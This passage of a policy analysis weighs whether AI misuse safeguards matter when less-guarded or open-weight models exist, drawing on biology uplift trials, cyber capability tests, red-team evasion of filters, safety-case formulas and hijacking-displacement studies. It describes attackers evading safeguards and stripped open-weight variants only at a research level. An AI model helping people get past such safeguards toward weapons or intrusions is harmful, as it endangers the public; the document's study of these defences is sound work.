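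Even so, the premise that several models are capable enough has gained support since Adler wrote. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and ranked it as the best model, or among the few best, on tests of expert biological knowledge, where it outscored every human expert. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability. Anthropic guards Claude Opus 4.8 because it judges that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training towards known kinds of biological weapon, but Google places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. So at least two companies were selling models that they considered dangerous enough to need special protection.

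Open-weight models followed some months behind. CAISI judged Z.ai's model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier and seven months after Claude Opus 4. A downloadable model of at least Opus 4's general ability was therefore probably available thirteen months after Opus 4. If Anthropic was right to worry about Opus 4, the same worry may apply to Z.ai's model. That inference is uncertain because CAISI measured ability in mathematics, software, science and computer security. On sensitive biology, it checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

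It is also uncertain whether the level Anthropic worried about is high enough to matter in a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work, some with mid-2025 models. The models produced no statistically significant overall gain, though there were signs of one on individual steps. The trial could have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to complete the work. Adler had raised related doubts, noting that few people want to commit such an attack and that materials may be harder to obtain than knowledge, but he thought it unwise to rely on either.

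Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has weak safeguards against cyber misuse but trails the leading models in capability. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined it in July 2026, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models, with some of their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

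Whether such a model is capable enough depends on the target. The testers judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in, and for those targets its lack of effective safeguards may well set the level of protection. An attacker facing a well-defended network would gain much more from a stronger model, so that model's safeguards would matter. The same probably applies to weapons, since making a simple poison takes far less help than engineering a virus. The least-guarded capable model may therefore differ from one kind of attack to another.

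### Access and knowledge

Marshall and colleagues argue that "model shopping" takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) are less sure. They list conditions under which a company could relax its safeguards to a rival's level without raising the risk of misuse. Two of them are that attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it, and they rate both as questionable.

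On access, they think that switching models is probably easy in most cases but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be relatively difficult. CAISI, for example, ran Z.ai's model on data-centre chips, not on an office computer. An attacker can avoid this by using a company that hosts open-weight models and sells access to them, but that company could monitor him, so he loses some of the advantage of an open-weight model. FAR.AI's word "reachable" therefore matters, because access is a small obstacle for an organised group but may not be for an isolated amateur, the person whom safeguards are most likely to stop.

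To find the least-guarded capable model, an attacker needs to know both how well each model is guarded and how capable it is. He can test a model's safeguards by asking, since a refusal is obvious. Judging its capability is much harder, because a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Williams and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use a well-known model without knowing about a riskier one. The safeguards on popular models protect against such an attacker, whatever the least-guarded developer does.

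Public rankings such as FAR.AI's and SecureBio's make it easier to find out which models are poorly guarded. Their creators accept this to put pressure on lax developers, and FAR.AI withheld some of the attacks it knew of. The rankings go out of date quickly. Of the four models that Marshall and colleagues retested, one rose by 28 percentage points within weeks and two fell by 12 and 15. Even specialists have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026).

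Even so, a developer cannot safely rely on attackers being badly informed, because a persistent attacker can learn by trial and error and an organised one can find an expert to check the answers. The premise that attackers know their options is roughly true of the most dangerous attackers and doubtful for the rest.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The premise about published weights has held up best. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. Licence terms that forbid misuse have had little effect. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by the same three writers, reports that thousands of variants of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed were already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. CAISI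 adds that because it tested Z.ai's model with prompts alone, its results give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix weak safeguards. One of the closed models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused 45.5 percent of the dangerous questions in May and 73.5 percent in July, after its developer strengthened the filtering, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Weak safeguards on a closed model may therefore set the level of protection for a few weeks, while a capable enough open-weight model sets it for as long as the attack remains possible.

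This makes testing before release especially important for open-weight developers, but few disclose much of it. OpenAI is an exception. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, it delayed the release for more safety tests and trained the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, and Özcan and colleagues found no comparable evaluations from either. They also report that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

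Later disclosures show little improvement. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results on safeguards or offensive cyber capabilities. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral to publish a full safety framework, and its reviewers gave all four an F for risk assessment. A company may test its models and keep the results private, so outsiders can't tell a model that its developer found harmless from one that nobody tested.

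A weakness in OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss is that a developer can justify a release slightly more dangerous than the last by comparing it with models already available. The next developer can then use that model as its baseline. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

Suppose that two developers offer models that would each give an attacker 8 points of uplift, and that each developer's safeguards block half of it. The attacker gets 4 points from either model. If one developer blocks 90 percent, he uses the other model and still gets 4. If both do, he gets 0.8. A government that could direct both developers would therefore require the change, but a developer acting alone would not spend the money, because the attacker would still get 4 points.

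Most people who make the shopping-around argument reach the same conclusion as the government. Adler wants mandatory domestic testing and agreements between the major powers. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use, and SecureBio's researchers want a shared definition of dangerous biological content that every frontier developer would refuse to provide. They reason that once all frontier models reliably refuse a request, an attacker gains nothing by trying another one.

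By the same reasoning, as Williams and colleagues point out, a company might ask why it should spend time and money on safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. Some companies' safety frameworks already allow them to lower their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases citing competitors. SecureBio states in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that the most robust safeguards "offer little practical security" while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That statement could be used equally well to argue for regulation or for cutting a company's safety budget.

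If some attackers never look beyond the best-known model, or if the permissive models can't help with the hardest step, a common minimum standard still reduces the risk, though by less than its supporters expect. In either case, a developer that cut its safeguards to match the weakest model's would increase the risk, and might not learn this until after an attack. Uncertainty about whether the least-guarded model sets the level of protection is therefore a stronger reason against relaxing safeguards than against a minimum standard, whose main drawbacks are its cost and the legitimate research it might obstruct.

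Open-weight models limit both conclusions. If a published model can already give an attacker all the help he needs for a certain kind of attack, a new minimum standard comes too late for that kind of attack, and so does extra caution by any one developer. Both can still help against attacks that need a more capable model than any yet published.

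## The view that safeguards on stronger models still count

A published model without safeguards gives every attacker a minimum level of help, limited by what that model can do. If the guarded models are more capable, their safeguards still keep attackers from getting the extra help those models could provide. People who hold this view accept that attackers can go to the least-guarded developer, but reply that those attackers get worse advice and that everyone else gains time until the unguarded models improve.

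### A gap multiplied by the time it lasts

In the three-model example, A, B and the unguarded C offer 10, 8 and 3 points of uplift, but safeguards reduce A's to 0.5 and B's to 4. If C's developer publishes a successor with an uplift of 6, that model becomes the attacker's best option. The risk rises from 4 to 6, and strengthening the safeguards on A or B would not lower it.

But if A's developer removed its safeguards, the risk would rise from 6 to 10. Those safeguards still prevent 4 points of risk, down from 6 before the successor came out. B's safeguards now prevent 2 points, down from 4. If an open-weight model had an uplift of 8, B's safeguards would no longer prevent any risk, and at an uplift of 10, neither would A's.

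The value of a safeguard is therefore the size of the gap multiplied by how long it lasts. Suppose C's successor remains the best open-weight model for a year, until someone publishes a model with an uplift of 10. A's safeguards prevent 4 points of risk for those 12 months, or 48 point-months. If open-weight models instead improve steadily from 6 to 10 over the year, the gap averages 2 points and the value falls to 24 point-months.

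The number of attackers matters as much as the gap. If one attacker makes an attempt during the year, a gap of 4 points prevents 0.04 successful attacks on average, and if ten attackers do, it prevents 0.4. Nobody knows how many there would be. Some might also wait a year and get the 10 points anyway, in which case A's safeguards only delay them. The delay helps if they lose interest, if the police find them, or if other people use the year to prepare.

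A's developer will probably release stronger models too. If the best closed model's uplift rises by half a point a month and open-weight models follow six months behind, the gap stays at 3 points. But uplift for any one kind of attack stops rising once a model helps as much as any adviser could, and open-weight models then catch up.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gave this gained time a name in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), which argues against plans to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She notes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

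She therefore separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". Finding out who has the most powerful AI is a frontier target, which a government can pursue by watching the largest computing clusters. Stopping novices from getting help with a known virus is a fixed-capability target, because the government has to control a set level of ability that may need a world-class cluster at first and run on a home computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

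An **adaptation buffer** is the limited period between when a dangerous capability appears in frontier models and when it spreads to models that anyone can get. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm caused by a given level of spread.

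Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay when the capability becomes widely available, and she values the current lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents for this reason. The other is to recognise the danger sooner. Suppose open-weight models match a closed model 12 months after its release. If the closed model's developer takes four months after release to notice the danger, defenders have eight months. If a trial reveals the danger three months before release, they have 15.

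This argument depends on safeguards more than Toner's essay makes explicit. If a closed model helps anyone who asks, attackers have the capability from the day of its release, so there is no buffer. The buffer ends when any developer releases a poorly guarded model with that capability, even if the others' models are well guarded. The weakest-link rule therefore still applies among equally capable closed models.

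Toner doesn't claim that the buffers will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, someone could find a technique that makes published models much better at hacking, and the owners of critical infrastructure could be very slow to improve their security. In 2025 she thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Z.ai's downloadable model probably matches Claude Opus 4 in general ability, so this buffer may have run out.

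### What the delay might be worth

A forum post from soon after Opus 4's release, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, makes a rare attempt to quantify the difference in harm. It estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

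Most of the figure comes from a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid, which the author says killed around 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1 percentage points a year would account for 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching the full figure requires a chance "somewhat more" than that, as the author puts it, or worse pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent. If the estimate is right, each month of delay would save about 8,000 lives, provided the closed models' safeguards hold for that month.

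The author nevertheless declines to campaign against open-weight releases, because they let outside researchers study how to keep AI systems under control and the author thinks losing control of AI is the larger danger. That argument concerns a different risk and doesn't change what it would take to close the gap. The author also expects that publishing weights would probably do net harm once models could make AI research about 1.5 times faster, or could copy themselves and operate independently. In the author's view, the danger from biological weapons would be much higher once models could speed up weapons research.

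The blogger Scott Alexander is similarly neutral in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and thinks this lead would give people time to prepare if open-weight AI systems themselves turned hostile. For misuse by criminals and terrorists, he expects the warning to come from smaller attacks. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that a poisoning campaign that kills two people instead of one will be enough to make governments act. He notes that the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero.

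Alexander acknowledges the main weakness of his argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that a large attack may become possible before any small one happens. If attempts come at random, once every five years on average, and AI takes a year to go from enabling small attacks to enabling large ones, the chance of no attempt in that year is about 82 percent. He answers that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will alarm people first. But even at an average of one attempt a year, the chance of none in that year is about 37 percent, and an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators discover that AI helped.

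Hacking is a better warning sign because it happens constantly. But a ban on publishing weights would not recall those already published, so the warning would have to come while the best open-weight models were still too weak for the worst attacks. That again depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models, and on safeguards that keep attackers from using the stronger ones.

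### Whether more capable models give more help in the laboratory

These arguments all depend on a more capable model giving an attacker more real help. If the true uplift from A and C were close to zero, the gap between them would be too, and A's safeguards would add almost no protection.

The largest laboratory test of whether models help novices is the trial that SecureBio's researchers cited, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters switched off.

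The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues registered this measure before the trial started, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

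Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed each of 21 steps.

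They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Compared with the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate, that is a gain of about 2 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 2 to a gain of 9. The models of mid-2025 might have given novices no useful uplift, or enough to more than double their chances.

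Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The trial compared AI with the internet, so it doesn't show whether a better model helps more than a worse one, but it gives some reasons to doubt that it does. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. If novices fail because they lack manual skill or don't know what to ask, a more knowledgeable model may not help them much.

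A later analysis of the participants' conversations, however, provides the best evidence so far that capability matters in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. One of them recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. The models' mistakes were therefore part of the reason the novices failed, and newer models have corrected some of those mistakes. But this evidence concerns the quality of the advice, and whether novices would have succeeded with the better advice remains untested.

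### Trials of planning and computer work

Gains are much larger on tasks that require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with AI. They report this as a 4.16-fold improvement, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which is somewhat higher than the ratio of the two percentages. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared.

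Some details of the study bear on the gap between models. The models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, but only 11 percent of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on the results. In the one set of problems where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, the AI group did no better than the others, which suggests that a strong model adds least when the attacker already has the right document.

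Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the AI group showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The view that safeguards on stronger models count depends on those safeguards working, and in mid-2025 they mostly did not work for questions like these.

The attacker's training also affects the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a strong model's safeguards matter most against attackers with that training, and trials of novices understate the safeguards' value.

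Several developers have run trials in which people only write a plan. *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), an article on the Brazilian news site Último Segundo, reports two experiments that Anthropic described in September 2026. A 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures showed no evidence that Claude helped. In a later one, participants had up to two days to plan how to obtain biological weapons. Those who used the Claude 4 models with safeguards off scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet, and the effect was strongest for Opus 4, the most capable model in that family. This fits the assumption well, though the two experiments set different tasks and the later one tested only planning, not whether participants could obtain a weapon.

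Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) got a more mixed result with a stricter method. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they tested how well people could plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Participants had some relevant college education but no degree in the subject. One group planned without the model, one planned with it, and one planned without it and then used it to revise. Experts scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written it.

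The model's instructions sometimes received ratings equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. A model can therefore explain like an expert without measurably improving people's plans. They compared one model with public tools, so the result again provides little evidence about the gap between two models.

The trial that compares models directly is also one of the smallest. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, describes it in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which led Beam by about ten percentage points on a test of advanced biology but did not lead on two tests of virology and pathogen knowledge. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4.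 One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56 points, and the group's average without that score would have been about 1.1. Eight people in the Kimi K3 group and nine in the Beam group scored zero.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without AI for comparison. It also doesn't show that a more capable model helps more, since one person produced most of the difference. Beam's stricter refusals might also explain some of that difference, in which case the scores would reflect net uplift rather than capability.

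Developers say less about skilled and well-funded attackers, who may gain the most from the strongest models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped several scientists who were using its models for work that could contribute to biological weapons. According to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* article, some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories abroad. These experts evidently thought a closed, guarded model was worth using, although their attempts don't show how much it would have helped them. The summary also quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who considers the net effect of present chatbots on biosecurity "relatively limited" and worries more about specialised models trained directly on genetic data.

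The evidence for the assumption is clearer for hacking than for biological weapons, because testers can run a whole simulated hacking attack but can't run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. In one simulated attack, the strongest American models got much further than Kimi K3 did.

### The threshold objection

Even if stronger models generally help attackers more, a weaker, less-guarded model may be enough for an easy attack. In that case, the stronger model's safeguards protect only against harder attacks.

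The table applies this to A and C and omits B. It uses the earlier figures for the known virus and separate invented figures for the other two attacks. For simplicity, A's safeguards are assumed to deny everything.

| Attack | A's uplift if unguarded | C's uplift | Prevented by A's safeguards | Uplift of C's successor | Prevented after the successor appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple poison | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
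| Known virus | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| New virus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A's safeguards never mattered for the poison. They matter less for the known virus with each open-weight release, and eventually they will matter only for the new virus.

Some evidence suggests that open-weight models have already reached the lower rows of this table. Reflection compared 13 open-weight models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, compared with a reference score of 31 percent for experts, and the top five were within one point of each other. If expert knowledge is enough for an attack, those models have it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. An attacker on that path may need so little help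 that a modest model would be enough.

One reply is that the harder attacks would kill the most people. Suppose the poison would kill ten people and the new virus ten million. Two percentage points of uplift on the poison add 0.2 expected deaths per attempt, and one point on the new virus adds 100,000. Safeguards that cover only the last row of the table can therefore prevent more expected deaths than safeguards on all the other rows. This depends on someone attempting the harder attack, and terrorists who want a quick result may prefer the poison.

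Another reply is that test scores are poor evidence that a model suffices for misuse. The models in the Hong trial were among the best at answering biology questions, yet the novices who used them still failed almost every time. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found leading models at or above expert level on multi-step computer tasks such as designing DNA fragments, but it too measures what models can do, not what people achieve with them. How capable a model must be also depends on the user. A model that is sufficient for a trained virologist may be useless to a novice who can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes would help the novice more. Among novices using AI in Zhang and colleagues' study, the correction of major errors seemed to account for more of the gain than explanations did.

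The objection therefore holds for easy attacks and for skilled attackers, and is unproven for the rest. Most uplift trials can't settle the remaining cases because they compare a model with the internet, which shows only whether AI helps at all. To measure how much A's safeguards add, researchers would need to compare A, with its safeguards off, against the best open-weight model. A third group with only the internet would show whether either model helps. Each group should include both novices and people with some training, and, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, the researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would count.

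Such a trial would be expensive. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times the size of the groups in the Hong trial, to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Counting progress through the smaller steps, as Hong and colleagues did afterwards, would need fewer people but would be weaker evidence about finished weapons. Because the gap closes over time, researchers would also have to repeat the comparison as new open-weight models come out, which would show how many months pass before one gives people as much help in the laboratory as the closed model did. Benchmark scores can't show this, because an open-weight model may match the closed model on a test long before or long after it gives people as much help in the laboratory.

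If people using the open-weight model did as well as those using model A, A's safeguards would provide no protection for that task, and the case for keeping them would have to rest on harder attacks. If they did clearly worse, A's safeguards would be worth having until some open-weight model closed the gap between the two groups.

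## The view that every safeguard adds, because blocked attackers do not all switch

A's greater capability is one reason for its developer to keep strict safeguards. The developer would still have a reason if a less-guarded rival were just as capable, because not everyone whom A refuses goes to the rival. Some people don't know that another model would help them. Some keep working on the model they already use, some give up, and the police may catch others while they are still trying. Each developer's safeguards stop some attackers whom no other developer's would have stopped, so protection partly adds up across developers.

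Criminologists use the term **displacement** for a blocked offender's move to another target, method or supplier, as when a customer refused by one gene-synthesis company orders from another. The least-guarded model sets the level of protection only if all, or nearly all, blocked attackers switch to it.

### When a safeguard would be redundant

Williams and colleagues set three conditions for a company to match an equally capable rival's weaker safeguards without raising the risk of misuse. Their brief is mainly a survey of companies' safety frameworks.

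The two assumptions they call "questionable" are that attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Someone may not realise that an AI model could help him, and a second poorly guarded model makes him more likely to come across one that will. Others may already be using the company's model and find the rival's awkward to run.

Finally, an attacker must gain nothing from having both models. They consider this "unlikely", since models used together can do more than either alone.

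These three verdicts are judgements. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the third and nothing for the first two. They also don't estimate how many attackers would fail to switch, so they can show that lowering a safeguard may do harm, but not how much.

### Some attackers switch and some stay

The three-model example gives a rough idea of how much partial switching matters. A, B and C leave net uplifts of 0.5, 4 and 3 points. Suppose half the attackers know these figures and switch freely, so they use B and get 4 points. The other half stay with their original model, which is A for 70 percent of them, B for 20 percent and C for 10 percent. Their average is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.45 points. The average over all attackers is about 2.7 points.

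If f is the share of attackers who switch freely, n_i the net uplift of model i and m_i the share of the remaining attackers who use model i, then

average risk = f × max n_i + (1 − f) × (m_1 n_1 + m_2 n_2 + … )

When f is 1, only the best option counts. When f is 0, the risk is a weighted sum, and the most popular models have the largest weights. The table shows the result for f = ½ after each of four separate changes.

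| Safeguards | Attackers who switch | Attackers who stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 4 | 1.45 | 2.73 |
| A denies 99% | 4 | 1.17 | 2.59 |
| A denies 60% | 4 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| B denies 90% | 3 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| A denies nothing | 10 | 8.10 | 9.05 |

Sixty percent is A's matching level, so a developer that looked only at the best option available to attackers would conclude that relaxing A's safeguards from 95 to 60 percent was harmless. But the average risk rises 45 percent, to about 4, because most of the attackers who never look beyond one model are using A.

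Strengthening B still helps far more than strengthening A. Raising B to 90 percent lowers the average by 0.8 points, while raising A to 99 percent lowers it by 0.14. Every safeguard adds protection in this example, but a regulator who can make only one demand should make it of B's developer.

The added risk from relaxing A depends on two unknown shares: how many attackers stay with A, and how much of a model's help they can turn into results. It is 2.45 points multiplied by the share who stay, so it falls from 1.2 points if half stay to about 0.25 if only one in ten does. Those who stay may also be less dangerous, because people who don't look for a better model may be worse at everything else an attack requires. If half stay but can turn only a fifth of a model's help into results, the added risk is again about 0.25 points.

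A's developer can also reduce the risk from attackers who do switch, if it catches some of them before they leave. Suppose 70 percent of them try A first because it is the best known, and A's developer reports one in ten of these to the police, who stop them. Seven percent of the switching attackers then never reach B, and the group's average falls from 4 points to about 3.7, which A's refusals alone would not have achieved.

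### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

The example simply assumes how many attackers persist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include persistence in a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's safety case covers an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give novices meaningful help in causing large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts on which they spend more than two weeks.

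The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that represents the help such a person would need. A red team of hired testers and members of the public competing for rewards then tries to get answers past the safeguards. The developer records how long each tester takes and how many requests they get answered. Testers who trigger the account-banning system keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time it would take to replace one, which it measures in a separate test. The result is a curve that relates time spent on evasion to the number of requests answered.

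The developer then needs two curves that rest on expert judgement. One gives the novice's chance of success after he has worked for a time t, written p(t). The other, f(t), gives the spread of times that novices are willing to spend. If there are a attempts a year and each success does damage D, then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over how long people keep going. Safeguards enter by stretching p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time he loses to evasion, and he has made the same progress at the end:

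p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a third of novices quit after two months, a third after four and a third after six. The filter delays each novice by two months, after which he has a way around it that works for every request. A novice who quits after four months has therefore made only two months' progress. The table gives the chance of success in percent.

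| Novice quits after | No AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

The unguarded model adds 3.8 percentage points to the average novice's chance of success, and the guarded one adds 1.2. At ten attempts a year, the safeguards prevent about 0.27 successful attacks annually. Anyone with enough time could get past the filter in this example, but some people run out of time first. A safeguard can therefore prevent attacks even if every tester eventually defeats it.

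Clymer and colleagues don't account for blocked attackers switching to another AI model. They compare a world with the assistant to a world with no AI assistant, and they fix the number of attempts. In their formula, a blocked novice either keeps trying to get past the same filter or runs out of time. Other AI models appear only among the tools that testers may use to get around the safeguards.

In the example, the safeguards prevent less risk if novices can also use another model. Suppose that an unguarded open-weight model offers chances of 1, 2 and 3 percent after two, four and six months, which average 2 percent. A novice who doesn't know how long he will last does better with that model than with the guarded one. The risk is therefore 2 percent instead of 1.7, and the guarded model's safeguards prevent 2.3 points of risk instead of 2.7. If the open-weight model were as good as the unguarded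 assistant, the safeguards would prevent nothing, but the formula would still give 2.7 points.

Leaving out switching has one advantage. The method compares a model with a world without AI, so a developer that follows it can't use a rival's carelessness to make its own model look harmless. To include switching, the developer could replace each p(t) with the best chance a novice could get by that time from any model he knows about. It would then need similar curves for its rivals' models and an estimate of which models novices know about.

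Persistence also affects what happens when a safeguard fails after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a trick that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level, because novices who were already working needed time to use the extra help. They therefore allow the developer one month to fix the problem or restrict access, but add that some kinds of attack would be too quick for this. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The least certain input may be how much time a would-be mass murderer is willing to spend, which they would estimate by surveying experts.

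### What hijackers did after 1973

Few people have attempted mass-casualty attacks with AI's help, so the evidence on whether blocked attackers switch to other means comes from other cases. The most useful is the installation of metal detectors at American airports in January 1973. The measure had a definite start date and blocked one kind of attack, and researchers had records of other kinds.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, by type of attack. Their statistical model predicted the number of each type from the past numbers of all types, so it could capture shifts between types, and they tested whether the numbers changed when a policy began. They found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and seizures of buildings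 with hostages. Stronger embassy defences reduced these seizures in the long run but increased assassinations.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, describe a steep fall in hijackings and a large rise in other hostage-taking in the three years after airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973. They find the switch unsurprising, since both kinds of attack can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity. Kidnappings also caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so the detectors may have made some terrorists more dangerous. Other terrorists kept hijacking planes and adapted to the detectors. Between 1978 and 1981, some smuggled plastic guns aboard, and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable.

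Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a 2006 review in which Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. They found no statistically significant effect on the total number of attacks.

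The pooled result is weaker evidence than five independent studies would provide, because four of the five used data from between 1968 and 1988 and probably covered many of the same incidents. A statistically insignificant change in the total also doesn't prove that the total stayed the same. Still, this is the best evidence that organised attackers switch when blocked.

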